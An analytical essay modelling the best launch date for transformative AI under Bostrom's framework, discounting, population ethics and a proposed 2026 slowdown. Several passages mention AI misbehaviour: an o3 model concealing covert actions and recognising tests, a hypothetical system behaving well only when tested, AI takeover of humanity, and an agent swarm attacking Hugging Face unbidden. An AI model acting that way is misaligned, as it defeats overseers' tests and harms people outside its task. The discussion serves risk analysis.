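Assuming a constant death rate of 0.76% causes an error in the other direction, because the people now alive will age. In the simplified age-based model used earlier for deaths during a wait, their yearly death rate rises from 0.76% today to about 0.90% in ten years and 1.1% in 20. The one-more-year rule still works if we replace m0 with each year's death rate among people alive today. The best date is then the first on which the risk has fallen to that year's threshold.

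| Death rate before launch | 20% risk today, 10% progress | 50% risk today, 5% progress |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 2.5% | Wait 8 months, launch at 19% risk | Wait 8.8 years, launch at 32% risk |
| Rising with age from 0.76% | Wait 9.7 years, launch at 7% risk | Wait 21 years, launch at 17% risk |
| Constant 0.76% | Wait 11.3 years, launch at 6% risk | Wait 28 years, launch at 12% risk |

The middle row is the best estimate of the three. Using a full life table would change it somewhat, but the wait would return to eight months only if the death rate were about three times as high.

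This correction changes the model's practical conclusion more than any other input considered so far. In Bostrom's version of the 20% case, waiting eight months adds less than a year to an expected 1,120 years, so people might as well launch at once. With the age-based death rates, launching after 9.7 years gives the average person about 1,208 expected years, more than 70 years above the 1,134 or so from launching after eight months.

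The 11-year figure does describe one realistic situation, in which a government repeats the calculation every year for everyone then alive. Newborns replace the people who die, so the death rate stays near 0.76% as long as the age structure doesn't change, and the government waits about 11 years. A plan made only for the people alive today would launch more than a year and a half earlier. Bostrom notes a related danger, that the people in charge of the launch might always be neither very old nor very sick, and so be better off waiting longer.

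### Discounting and a better life after launch

So far every year has counted equally. With a discount rate ρ and quality weights q0 and q1, the launch threshold becomes

p* = [m0 + ρ − (q0/q1) × (m1 + ρ)] / (m0 + ρ + r)

The next table uses Bostrom's 2.5% death rate and shows the threshold when researchers remove 10% of the risk a year. A higher threshold means an earlier launch.

| Discount rate | Life equally good after launch | Twice as good | Ten times as good | Infinitely good |
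|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.6% | 18.9% | 19.1% | 19.2% |
| 3% | 15% | 25% | 32% | 34% |
| 5% | 13% | 28% | 39% | 42% |

The last column shows the highest risk at which launching could be justified, however good life after launch would be, while safety is still improving at this speed. At a 3% discount rate, that limit is 34%. There is a limit because making life after launch better increases both the benefit of a safer launch and the loss from waiting. Each year of waiting reduces the value of that life by about 5.5%, 2.5% because some people die before launch and 3% because the rest benefit later. But if the risk is 50%, a year of research raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. That is a gain of a tenth, which is more than the loss from waiting, so someone who cared only about reaching a wonderful future should wait.

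Discounting makes the launch date earlier in some columns and later in others. It makes the later centuries of a long life count for less, so there is less to gain from launching and more reason to protect the years people already have. This is its only effect if life is no better after launch, and the threshold falls. If life does improve, waiting also postpones the improvement, which an impatient person minds. With safety progress of 10% a year, this second effect outweighs the first once life after launch is more than about 1.23 times as good as life now, slightly above the limit of 1.17 that Jones's formula gives for wealth alone when γ is 2. With safety progress of only 1% a year, life would have to be about 3.4 times as good before impatience brought the launch forward.

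The death rate also matters less to people who discount the future and expect a much better life after launch, because their hurry comes mostly from impatience for that life rather than fear of dying first. With the same 20% risk and 10% progress, and a 3% discount rate, replacing the constant 2.5% death rate with age-based rates lengthens the best wait from 2.6 years to 11.5 if life is equally good after launch. If life is twice as good, the best wait rises from zero to 2.3 years. If it is ten times as good, launching immediately is best under either set of death rates.

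Bostrom also adds risk aversion, using the same exponent of 0.74. In his version with a 3% discount rate and life twice as good, risk aversion lengthens the best wait at a 50% risk from 6.7 years to 8.4 if researchers remove 10% of the risk a year. At a 20% risk, the best wait rises from zero to 1.1 years. A different formula for risk aversion, fitted to the same health studies, gives a wait of 7.4 years for the 50% risk.

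Some of the waits in his risk-averse table are only three or four days long. This is because he counts years of life from today, not from birth, so a 60-year-old has had none yet and the first few days are extremely valuable. Counting from birth would remove this oddity.

### Arriving quickly and then pausing

All of this assumes that transformative AI could launch today and that safety improves steadily. Bostrom's later model splits the wait into the time until AGI is technically ready to deploy and any deliberate pause after that. Before AGI is ready, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess how well their methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can examine the system itself, run it under restrictions and perhaps use it for safety research. He therefore expects safety to improve quickly at the start of the pause, then more slowly as researchers use up the easier improvements.

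The table shows the stages in one of his scenarios, with the risk that remains at the end of each.

| Stage of the pause | Share of risk removed per year | Risk left if the pause starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.3 years | 70% | 13.9% | 34.8% |
| Next year | 25% | 10.5% | 26.1% |
| Next five years | 5% | 8.1% | 20.2% |
| After that | 2% | Falls slowly | Falls slowly |

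Each stage has its own launch threshold because safety improves at a different speed in each. With a 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch, and no risk aversion, the thresholds for the first three stages are about 3%, 12% and 37%. A pause that begins at 50% risk should therefore continue for 1.3 years, when the risk is 26%, far above the second stage's threshold but below the third's. The threshold jumps whenever progress slows, which is why the same lengths of pause recur in his results for changing death rates.

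Bostrom thinks the length of the pause may be easier to control than the arrival date. Technical difficulty and competition for investment largely determine when AGI arrives, while a few company leaders or officials might decide how long to hold it back. But he also works out what people should do if they could make AGI arrive sooner. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should develop AGI quickly and then pause before launching it. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, researchers remove 5% of the risk a year until then, and launching today would carry a 50% risk. The best plan is to get AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years, so that launch comes 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. If the risk of launching today is 80%, the best plan is to take the full five years and then pause for 2.2 more.

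In the model, the burst is equally large whenever AGI arrives, so more years of slow research beforehand delay it without making it larger. Five years of that research would still remove about 23% of the risk. For someone who discounts at 3% and expects life to be twice as good after AGI, that reduction justifies a five-year wait only if the risk left after the burst is still above 37%.

Without those two assumptions, and with the age-based death rates, the limit is only about 12%. The burst lowers a present risk of 20% to 10.5%, so arriving quickly is still better, but it lowers a present risk of 50% only to 26%, so taking the extra years is better. Getting to AGI quickly therefore makes sense for someone who thinks the present risk is moderate or is impatient for a better life, but not for someone who puts the risk at 50% and only wants to live as long as possible.

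The model also includes no penalty for the hurry itself. A company that skipped five years of preparation might have fewer good ideas to try on the finished system, which would make the burst smaller too.

### How likely a burst of safety progress is

A pause of around a year is best only if researchers reduce the risk much more in the first year than in later years. Suppose instead that AGI arrives with a 20% risk and researchers reduce it by only 5% a year from the start. With Bostrom's death rate, it is best not to pause, whether or not people discount at 3% and expect life after AGI to be twice as good. With age-based death rates, no discounting and no change in quality of life, the best pause is about eight years.

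Bostrom gives reasons to expect a burst but has no data on its size, so the speeds in his scenarios are assumptions, and ambitious ones. To remove 70% of the risk a year instead of 5%, research has to advance about 23 times as fast (ln 0.3 divided by ln 0.95). Even removing 25% a year, as in the second stage, requires research to advance more than five times as fast.

Help from AI has so far produced nothing close to this. The AI Futures forecasters put the speedup for AI progress in general at 1.7 times. If AI sped up safety research by the same factor, 5% a year would become about 8.4%. A system on the verge of superintelligence would presumably help more, but people would have to rely on its work before they knew whether the system was safe. Most of the burst would probably have to come from access to the finished system.

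Experiments on existing models offer some support for that. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions such as secretly breaking rules or hiding relevant information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. That is a drop of about 97%, far more than 70%, and the researchers needed an existing model to achieve it.

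But the same experiments found that the trained model recognised more often that it was being tested, and that this recognition itself reduced covert actions, so part of the improvement may disappear outside the tests. Reducing covert actions in a test is also very different from reducing the risk of human extinction. Researchers with access to a system can evidently change its measured behaviour quickly, but this doesn't show that they can quickly make it safe.

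Access to the finished system may also be less of a turning point than Bostrom assumes, because safety researchers already work on the most capable models available. If transformative AI is a modest step beyond its predecessor, they will have learned most of what they need before it arrives and will have less to discover during the pause. They will have more to learn if it behaves in a new way, but then their earlier work will have done less to reduce the risk. Some burst of safety progress seems likely, but a rate of 70% a year, even for four months, is a guess, and a plan to race to AGI and fix it afterwards depends on that guess being roughly right.

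### Deciding by test results

Bostrom's final version drops the assumption that everyone knows the risk at launch. When AGI arrives, the risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99%, so the average is 50%. Safety research then lowers the true risk through the same stages as before. Each time it has removed another 20% of the risk, researchers test the system, which fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

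If researchers remove 70% of the risk a year, the first test comes about ten weeks into the pause, when the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass is more likely if the system is safe, so the average drops to 24% after a pass and rises to 64% after a failure. The second test comes after about seven months. Two passes bring the average down to 13%, and two failures leave it at 56%.

The people in charge should therefore decide which test results would lead them to launch and which would lead them to keep working, instead of choosing a date in advance. Bostrom finds the best such policy by computer, starting from the last possible decision and working backwards. Under this policy, a system launches early if it keeps passing its tests and late if it keeps failing them. The launch typically comes within a year or two, unless the true risk was high at the start.

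In the model, testing always increases the plan's expected value, but only by a small percentage, partly because the tests are infrequent and crude. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a handful of results isn't enough to distinguish them. Real tests could be more useful, because a failure can also show researchers what to fix.

They could also be worse, because a dangerous system that recognises a test might behave well until it is deployed. Suppose half of the systems that should fail the first test pass it this way. The average risk after a pass is then 34%, but anyone who trusted the test would believe it was 24%. With a 3% discount rate, life twice as good and 10% progress from then on, the launch threshold is 25%, so they would launch when they should have waited. As Bostrom points out, tests are worth little unless the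 people in charge are prepared to delay a launch because of them.

### If the risk falls unevenly

The formulas assume that researchers could eventually remove all of the risk, but some of it may come from problems that more research can't solve. If half of the risk in the first example, with a 50% risk today and 5% progress, is permanent, research can bring the total risk down towards 25% but no further. With Bostrom's death rate, the best wait then shrinks from 8.8 years to 13 months, and the risk at launch is 49%. On this calculation, people who are pessimistic about safety research should launch sooner than optimists who start from the same risk, provided the risk is below break-even.

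Progress might also come all at once. Suppose the risk stays at 50% until a breakthrough cuts it to 10%, and the chance of a breakthrough is 5% a year. Waiting for the breakthrough, however long it takes, gives an expected 853 years of life, compared with 700 for launching today. The wait would average 20 years, and a third of the people now alive would die before it ended. This case has no best date, because if waiting was right this year and nothing has changed, it is right next year too.

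In practice, every year without a breakthrough is a reason to think that one is less likely than people had hoped. Once the estimated yearly chance of a breakthrough falls below about 3%, launching at a 50% risk gives more expected years of life than waiting. Two people who agree about today's risk could therefore disagree by decades about the launch date if one expects steady improvement and the other is hoping for a single discovery.

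The risk could even rise during the wait, for example if a less careful developer caught up. Waiting would then lose lives and make the launch more dangerous. Under the one-more-year rule, launching immediately would be better at any risk below 97%. Whether a real pause would lower or raise the risk depends on who takes part and what they do with the time.

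## Counting people who do not yet exist

The launch dates calculated so far were the best ones for people alive today. If future people count too, extinction is a far greater loss, because it also prevents every later life.

### What delay and extinction cost

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated how many lives that might be. He imagined a civilisation spreading through the Virgo Supercluster, a region of galaxies that includes our own and contains about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, 10^23 could be alive at once. Each second of delay in settling the region would then mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. If people's minds could run on computers powered by those stars, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

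Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should put reducing extinction risk ahead of speed, because extinction loses the whole future and a delay loses only a small part of it. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity has a billion good years ahead and they are all equally valuable, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of the total value, about the same as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom estimated that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of "over 10 million years".

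At that rate, a year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk at launch by one part in a billion. For people alive today, with a 20% risk and the actual death rate of 0.76%, a year of delay has to lower the risk by about half a percentage point, roughly five million times as much.

On the total view, extra years before transformative AI matter almost entirely through their effect on extinction risk. Eight billion people living through one more ordinary year add very little value compared with all the lives that could follow. So giving humanity more time doesn't by itself justify a pause. If nobody used the time to make AI safer, a total utilitarian would see the pause as a small loss, and as a larger one if other dangers threatened humanity in the meantime.

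Bostrom also considered what a person-affecting utilitarian should do. If nobody now alive will live to see humanity settle space, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. He called this a very large disaster, but similar in scale to poverty, hunger and disease. However, he thought it overconfident to put the chance that some people now alive will live that long below about 1%. Those people might live for billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds, so even a 1% chance could be enormously valuable to them.

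But the size of this prize barely affects the best launch date. Like a better quality of life, a larger prize raises both the benefit of a safer launch and the loss from waiting. The best date depends mainly on the share of the prize lost with each year of waiting, which is roughly the death rate for people alive today and much smaller for humanity as a whole.

### How long the total view would wait

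Binder's timing model, which Bostrom credits in a footnote, sets the date by that smaller loss. It treats a successful launch as the start of a safe and immensely valuable future, and looks for the date that gives humanity the best chance of reaching it. Humanity has to survive the background extinction risk s until launch and then survive the launch itself, so the chance is

e^(−st) × (1 − p0 × e^(−rt))

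The earlier one-more-year rule applies with s in place of m0 and no danger after launch, so waiting is worthwhile while r × p is greater than s × (1 − p). People should therefore launch when the risk falls to

p* = s / (s + r)

Suppose the risk today is 20%, researchers remove 10% of the remaining risk each year, and s is 0.1% a year. The threshold is then 0.94%, and the risk takes 29 years to fall to it.

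| Launch date | Risk at launch | Chance that humanity survives until then | Chance of a successful launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| In 10 years | 7.0% | 99.0% | 92.1% |
| In 29 years | 0.94% | 97.1% | 96.2% |
| In 50 years | 0.10% | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| In 100 years | Almost 0 | 90.5% | 90.5% |

With the same risk and safety progress, the best wait for people now alive was 9.7 years in a model with age-based death rates. In that model, about a quarter of them, or two billion people, would die during a 29-year wait. On the total view, those deaths count, but they matter very little compared with the chance of losing every later generation.

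Background risk limits the wait because it threatens the whole future, whereas delay removes only a tiny part of it. If humanity has a billion good years ahead, a year of delay loses a billionth of them. A 0.1% chance of extinction loses a thousandth of them on average, which is a million times as much. If lost time were the only downside of waiting, the best wait would be about 160 years.

The best wait therefore depends heavily on s. A yearly risk of 0.1% is at the top of the range given earlier for engineered pandemics. At the central estimate of 0.034%, the best wait is 39 years, and at 0.01% it is 51 years. If s were 1%, the best wait would be only eight years, and the launch would carry a risk of 8.7%.

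Under the total view, the best launch date and the risk worth accepting depend on how much research can reduce the danger. If research can never make the launch safer, waiting only adds background risk, so the best choice in the model is to launch at once, however dangerous that is. If research can remove only half of the 20% risk, the best date is in 23 years, when the risk is still about 11%. Both results assume that a successful launch ends the background risk. Someone who thinks humanity could end it another way, such as through better defences against pandemics, has less reason to launch a dangerous AI.

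A government that cares only about its own country may choose to launch transformative AI much earlier. If it sees a 1% chance each year that a war will destroy the country, it should launch once the risk of extinction from AI falls to 8.7%, although humanity would do better to wait about another 20 years. A discovery that cut this risk from 15% to 8% could therefore make extinction more likely overall, because the government would then consider AI safe enough to launch.

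### If AI replaces humanity

An AI that killed everyone might go on to settle the galaxy, whereas an asteroid that did so might leave nobody to build a civilisation. Some opponents of delay conclude that extinction by AI would be terrible for the eight billion people who died, but need not prevent a future civilisation. If AIs' lives mattered as much as ours, most of the future value described in *Astronomical Waste* would survive. The decision would then depend largely on what happens to people now alive, many of whom would die during a long delay.

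We can use Binder's model to test how much this matters. Let v be the value of a future run by AIs after humans die out, as a share of the value of a successful launch. A failed launch then loses only 1 − v of the future, which changes the threshold to s / ((s + r) × (1 − v)). With the same inputs as before, the best wait is 29 years if v is zero, 22 years if it is a half and seven years if it is 90%. Launching today is best only if v is above about 95%. So under the total view, showing that AI successors might have lives worth living isn't enough to justify launching today.

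People who expect v to be low often argue that AIs may not be conscious, and a civilisation of machines that felt nothing would have no welfare. But many philosophers think consciousness depends on what a system computes rather than what it is made of, in which case a computer could be conscious. Anyone who relies on the figure of 10^29 lives a second has already accepted that computers could be conscious, since those lives run on computers. It doesn't follow that every advanced AI would be conscious. A simulation of a human brain copies the processes that produce our experiences, whereas an AI might work very differently.

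Other people expect v to be low because the AIs might want the wrong things. Humans care about things such as friendship, pleasure and fairness, and an AI with unrelated goals would have no particular reason to fill the universe with them. Opponents of delay reply that this argument favours our own species, and that it would sound like prejudice if we replaced "human values" with "North American values". They add that we know too little about AI's future goals to say whether its civilisation would be better or worse than ours.

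The comparison with North Americans is only partly fair. People on every continent care about their own happiness and their children's, but an AI might have been trained to pursue something that has nothing to do with anyone's welfare. Not knowing its goals doesn't make v equal to 1, but it would also be a mistake to assume that v is zero. For example, if there is a 50% chance that an AI civilisation would be as good as ours, a 40% chance that it would contain no welfare and a 10% chance that it would contain as much suffering as ours contained happiness, the average v is 0.4.

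Someone can value humanity's survival for its own sake and refuse to exchange it for an AI civilisation, however happy. This view is coherent and probably common, but it depends on more than adding up welfare.

### Whether anyone can predict the far future

A second objection to long delays is that nobody can predict effects over billions of years. Experts disagree even about what a housing policy will do in 20 years. If a government proposed a devastating war because it would benefit people a billion years from now, hardly anyone would take the argument seriously. Opponents of delay think we should be equally skeptical of such arguments about AI and give most weight to effects we can foresee, such as the deaths that earlier medical progress would prevent.

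The objection holds for most long-term effects, but extinction is an exception. If everyone dies this century, we can predict with confidence that no humans will be alive in the next one. We don't know how good the lost future would have been, or whether humanity would soon have died out in some other way. These doubts reduce the expected value of the future, but not to zero.

If AI will eventually take over no matter what we do, a ten-year pause might only move the takeover back by ten years. To have a lasting effect, a delay would also need to change the AI that takes over, or prevent the takeover. The goals of the first superintelligence might shape everything that comes later, so ten years of safety research could matter for a very long time. But nobody has seen how such goals change over centuries, so this lasting effect is possible but has not been shown.

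A related argument is that people make technologies safer mostly by using them. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because engineers and doctors learned from accidents. This is a good reason to release limited AI systems gradually, but people can learn only from accidents that humanity survives.

Suppose a ten-year delay would lower the risk at launch from 20% to 19%. If we count only people now alive, we should clearly reject the delay, because about 8% of them would die during the wait. The total view favours the delay, because with s at 0.1% it raises the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 80.2%. If a single year of delay lowered the risk by ten percentage points, both views would favour waiting. Even people who distrust predictions about the distant future need to know how much a delay would lower the risk, and that depends on what researchers can achieve in the next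 few years.

### Between the two views

Many people care about their grandchildren's generation but not about 10^23 people in other galaxies. A strict person-affecting view excludes even most children who will be born next year, because the launch date affects which children are conceived. Bostrom makes an exception for fetuses and fertilised eggs, which already exist and may become people.

Leaving out these children looks worse if every generation does it. If ten generations each accepted a 10% extinction risk in the hope of living much longer, humanity would have a 65% chance of dying out. Defenders of the person-affecting view can reply that transformative AI may be a gamble that nobody has to repeat. But any generation that lost nothing by ignoring its successors could have said the same about its own gamble.

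Counting everyone alive on launch day isn't a good solution either. Roughly 130 million babies are born each year, so a ten-year delay would add 1.3 billion people to the count. The delay would look better partly because it adds people to the calculation. It is fairer to choose a period, such as the next 30 years, and count the same number of births under every launch date. This means treating a couple's next child as one person, whichever child they have.

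The table shows how this changes the best date if the risk is 20% today and researchers remove 10% of it each year. It uses the age-based death rates and assumes births stay at 130 million a year.

| Whose lives count | Best wait |
|---|---|
| People alive today | 9.7 years |
| They and the next 30 years of births | About 13 years |
| They and the next 100 years of births | About 18 years |
| Everyone who might ever live, with s at 0.1% | 29 years |

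The first three rows leave out background extinction risk. Including a risk of 0.1% a year would shorten those waits by one to two years. Counting children not yet born favours a later launch, because they can't die during the wait but a failed launch would prevent them from living. A person can therefore reject the total view and still want to wait several years longer than would be best for people now alive.

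Other theories of population ethics can also come close to the total view. *Population Ethics* defines the average view as focusing on average well-being instead of the total. If this average covers everyone who ever lives, a long and happy future raises it, so extinction is still a great loss. Once future people far outnumber past ones, adding more barely changes the average. But if the average includes all the animals that have ever lived, even an enormous human future may be small by comparison. Each additional happy generation then raises the average by almost as much as the one before, just as it raises the total.

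The person-affecting view may cover far more than eight billion people. Nothing we do can affect a civilisation a million light years away for at least a million years, so the people there when our influence first arrives will exist whatever we choose. If they live for a very long time, our descendants might help them. A delay of a few decades would hardly matter to them, but human extinction would prevent that help. This is a weak reason for caution, because nobody knows whether such civilisations exist or whether contact with us would benefit them.

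Even a few survivors among the people now alive could become an enormous population if technology could copy their minds and each copy counted as the original person. Some philosophers think nobody would survive being copied in this way. If they are right, copying would add nobody to the people who already count.

This possibility, like the very long lives in *Astronomical Waste*, can change the best launch date. Suppose the resources of space could support a fixed number of happy years, and people now alive would share them. If some died before launch, the survivors could use the dead people's share by living longer or copying themselves. The total for existing people would stay the same as long as some of them survived. A person-affecting utilitarian who cares only about this total should then wait almost as long as a total utilitarian, even though billions of people would die. Most person-affecting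 moralists would probably reject that conclusion, because they care about what happens to each person, and the survivors' extra years do nothing for those who died.

### If the danger never ends

All the very large numbers depend on humanity lasting a long time. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think extinction risk is high have less reason to expect this than they suppose. In his simplest model, every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. The expected value of the future is then only four centuries' worth if the risk is 20% a century, but nearly a thousand centuries' worth if it is 0.1%.

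In this model, reducing only this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth a tenth as much as the present century. Removing this century's risk completely is worth as much as one present century, because the same risk returns in the next. Even if the value of each century grows with the square of its number, the reduction from 20% to 18% is worth less than five present centuries.

The reduction is worth much more if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth less than half a century, because humanity will probably die out before the period ends. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth will end the danger soon enough. Political unity would encourage each country to count the whole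 world's losses instead of only its own. For countries with at least 5% of the world's people, this could make preventing extinction at most 20 times as important, which is far less than the required fall in risk.

If extinction risk stays at 20% per century forever, reducing the risk at launch by one percentage point is worth roughly four years of delay instead of ten million. The best launch date changes much less, because a smaller future makes both a safer launch and an earlier one less valuable. In the main example, the best wait is about 22 years if life after launch is far better than life now and the same danger continues before and after launch. Thorstad's argument therefore supports launching early less strongly than it supports the view that preventing extinction may not be vastly more important than reducing poverty.

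In a footnote, he also sets aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period. Binder assumes in the model that a successful launch does this. A superintelligence might detect new pandemics and prevent wars, but it might also invent weapons that nobody can defend against. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that the yearly risk might also be well below the 0.1% that the economist Nicholas Stern assumed. Ng suggested that Stern's figure was at least ten times too high. A yearly risk of 0.1% gives an expected future of 1,000 years, and a risk of 0.01% gives 10,000. If the two estimates are equally likely to be right, the expected future is the average, 5,500 years. Most of that average comes from the lower risk estimate, so people who are unsure about the risk should expect a longer future than their middle estimate of it suggests.

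### Acting when unsure which view is right

Someone who finds both the person-affecting view and the total view plausible still has to decide which launch date to favour. One method is to use expected value again, weighting an option's value under each view by the probability that the view is correct.

Weighing the total view against a view that counts only people now alive requires a common scale, such as years of life. A successful launch gives people now alive about 1.1 × 10^13 years (8.2 billion people with 1,400 years each). If ten billion people were alive on Earth at any time for the next billion years, they would live 10^19 years in total. Someone who gives the total view only a 1% chance of being right would therefore give its recommendation thousands of times as much weight as the other view's, and should wait almost exactly 29 years.

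Many people distrust a method that lets an unlikely theory determine the whole result because its numbers are larger. A year of life may also be an unfair unit for comparing theories that differ on whose years matter. Another option is to give a successful launch the same value on both views, so that each view's weight depends only on its probability. The best wait is then about 14 years if the two views are equally likely, and about 10 years if the total view has a 10% chance of being right.

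Continuing danger matters much more here than it did under the total view alone. If a 20% risk each century continues after launch, an individual can expect to live about 340 years instead of 1,400, and humanity can expect to last about 450. With a constant population, the years of life to be gained are then only about a third greater on the total view than on the person-affecting view. The total view no longer counts so many more years that it overwhelms the person-affecting view, so the probability someone assigns to each view matters again.

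The second method is a moral parliament, an imagined body in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its probability of being right, and the delegates negotiate and vote. A person who gives the person-affecting view a 70% chance and the total view a 30% chance would assign them 70 and 30 delegates out of 100. The total view gets no extra votes for the number of future lives at stake, so the delegates don't need a common scale for comparing what matters to each view.

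If the delegates voted only on the launch date, the majority could choose a wait of 9.7 years. But delegates can trade votes. Those who hold the total view would give up almost any other policy to reduce extinction risk, so they might support more money for hospitals in return for a longer wait. The result depends on the voting rules and on which other policies are negotiable, so a moral parliament doesn't produce a single date as the first method does.

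Both sets of delegates could agree to spend more on safety research. If this raised the yearly reduction in risk from 10% to 20%, the best wait would fall from 9.7 years to about eight for people now alive, and from 29 years to 17 on the total view. The gap between the two waits would shrink from 19 years to nine. The delegates could also fund treatments that keep more people alive until launch, which would make a longer wait less harmful to people now alive.

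## Evaluating a two-year slowdown from start to finish

In September 2026, the head of Anthropic proposed a slowdown of about this length in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used the time for safety research. He also knows what a delay can mean for patients, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

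### The proposal and what has happened since

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down now. AI had begun to help build its successors, and this had made progress much faster since the summer. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones.

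His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which would require an exemption from US antitrust law, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models throughout. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Infobae objected that letting outsiders watch a company doesn't slow it down.

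Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but neither man endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

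By the end of November, evaluators had started work at Anthropic, and the United States and China had agreed on a hotline for AI incidents. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed laws to slow it. One would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version of this rule. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

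These measures would cause far less than two years of delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. The 14-day wait, if it stayed in force, would add about four weeks to the time until AI can do nearly all white-collar work. The 60–90-day wait would add three and a half to five months, assuming, generously, that it covered every improvement from January 2027.

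Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check even the six weeks, because only the company knew the original date. It also objects that Anthropic's products kept coming out on schedule. Nobody has yet agreed to a slowdown of a year or two.

### The calculation

Suppose launching today carries a 20% risk of extinction and a slowdown would delay the launch by two years. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 124 million people would die during those two years, or 1.5% of the world's 8.2 billion people. The other 98.5% would then face a new extinction risk, p′, at launch. The last column of the table shows how far the risk has to fall for the delay to break even.

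| Whose lives count, and what success brings | Launch today | Launch in two years | Fall in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today, 1,400 years | 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years | 2.0 + 0.985 × (1 − p′) × 1,400 | 1.1 points |
| People alive today, 10% chance of 1,400 years and 40% chance of 20 extra years | 0.8 × 184 = 147 years | 2.0 + 0.985 × (1 − p′) × 182.7 | 0.7 points |
| People alive today, 20 extra years | 0.8 × 60 = 48 years | 2.0 + 0.985 × (1 − p′) × 58.6 | None |
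| People alive today, 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | 0.8 × 32.6 = 26.1 years | 1.9 + 0.928 × (1 − p′) × 32.6 | None |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | 0.8 × 65.1 = 52.1 years | 1.9 + 0.928 × (1 − p′) × 65.1 | 3.1 points |
| Total view, background extinction risk of 0.1% a year | 0.8 | 0.998 × (1 − p′) | 0.16 points |
| Total view, no background risk, a billion good years ahead | 0.8 | (1 − 2/10^9) × (1 − p′) | 1.6 in a billion |

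In the first row, 1.5% of people lose an 80% chance of living another 1,400 years, which lowers average life expectancy by about 17 years. People gain back two of those years by living through the delay, so a safer launch has to make up the other 15. Each percentage point of risk removed adds about 14 years, so the delay must reduce risk by about 1.1 points to break even. The rule for waiting one more year gives the same answer, about 0.54 points for each year of delay.

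If success adds only 20 years, the delay is worthwhile even if AI becomes no safer. Launching today brings a 20% chance of losing the next two years, an average loss of 0.4 years. Waiting costs 1.5% of people an 80% chance of 20 extra years, an average loss of 0.24. The delay therefore gains about two months per person, and the risk could rise by 0.3 points before that gain disappeared. (The 58.6 in the table is less than 60 because everyone is two years older by then.)

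At a 3% discount rate, the two-year delay is also worthwhile without any fall in risk if life after launch is no better than life now. If life after launch is twice as good, the risk has to fall by 3.1 points for the delay to be worthwhile. On the total view, the rule from *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* implies that almost any improvement in safety justifies the delay.

The required fall in risk depends little on the starting risk. In the 1,400-year case, it is 0.6 percentage points if today's risk is 50% and 1.3 points if it is 5%. But 1.3 points is about a quarter of a 5% risk, which is a lot to remove in two years. If today's risk is below about 1.4%, even removing all of it wouldn't make up for the delay.

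Age matters much more. In the age-based model used earlier, about 10% of 80-year-olds would die within two years, so an 80-year-old who hopes for 1,400 years should accept the delay only if it lowers the risk by at least about nine percentage points. A 20-year-old is so unlikely to die during the delay that they should accept it even if the risk doesn't fall at all.

### The rates people have stated

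A few people have said how much extra safety would justify a delay. In an online debate about speeding up AI, one commenter said that each year of delay would need to reduce existential risk by about 0.1 percentage points overall. The commenter assumed that the US government was already acting strongly against the danger, and allowed for the chance that a war or other shock during the wait would leave AI in worse hands. With human deaths as the only harm from waiting, the commenter's figure fell to 0.002 points.

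One commenter thought society would endorse a lower rate, nearer 0.01 points a year. Another thought common sense implied a higher one, closer to one point, because people spend so much on health care and so little on preventing extinction. The first commenter replied that people also spend very little on stopping ageing. Spending is a poor guide anyway, since no government has faced this choice directly.

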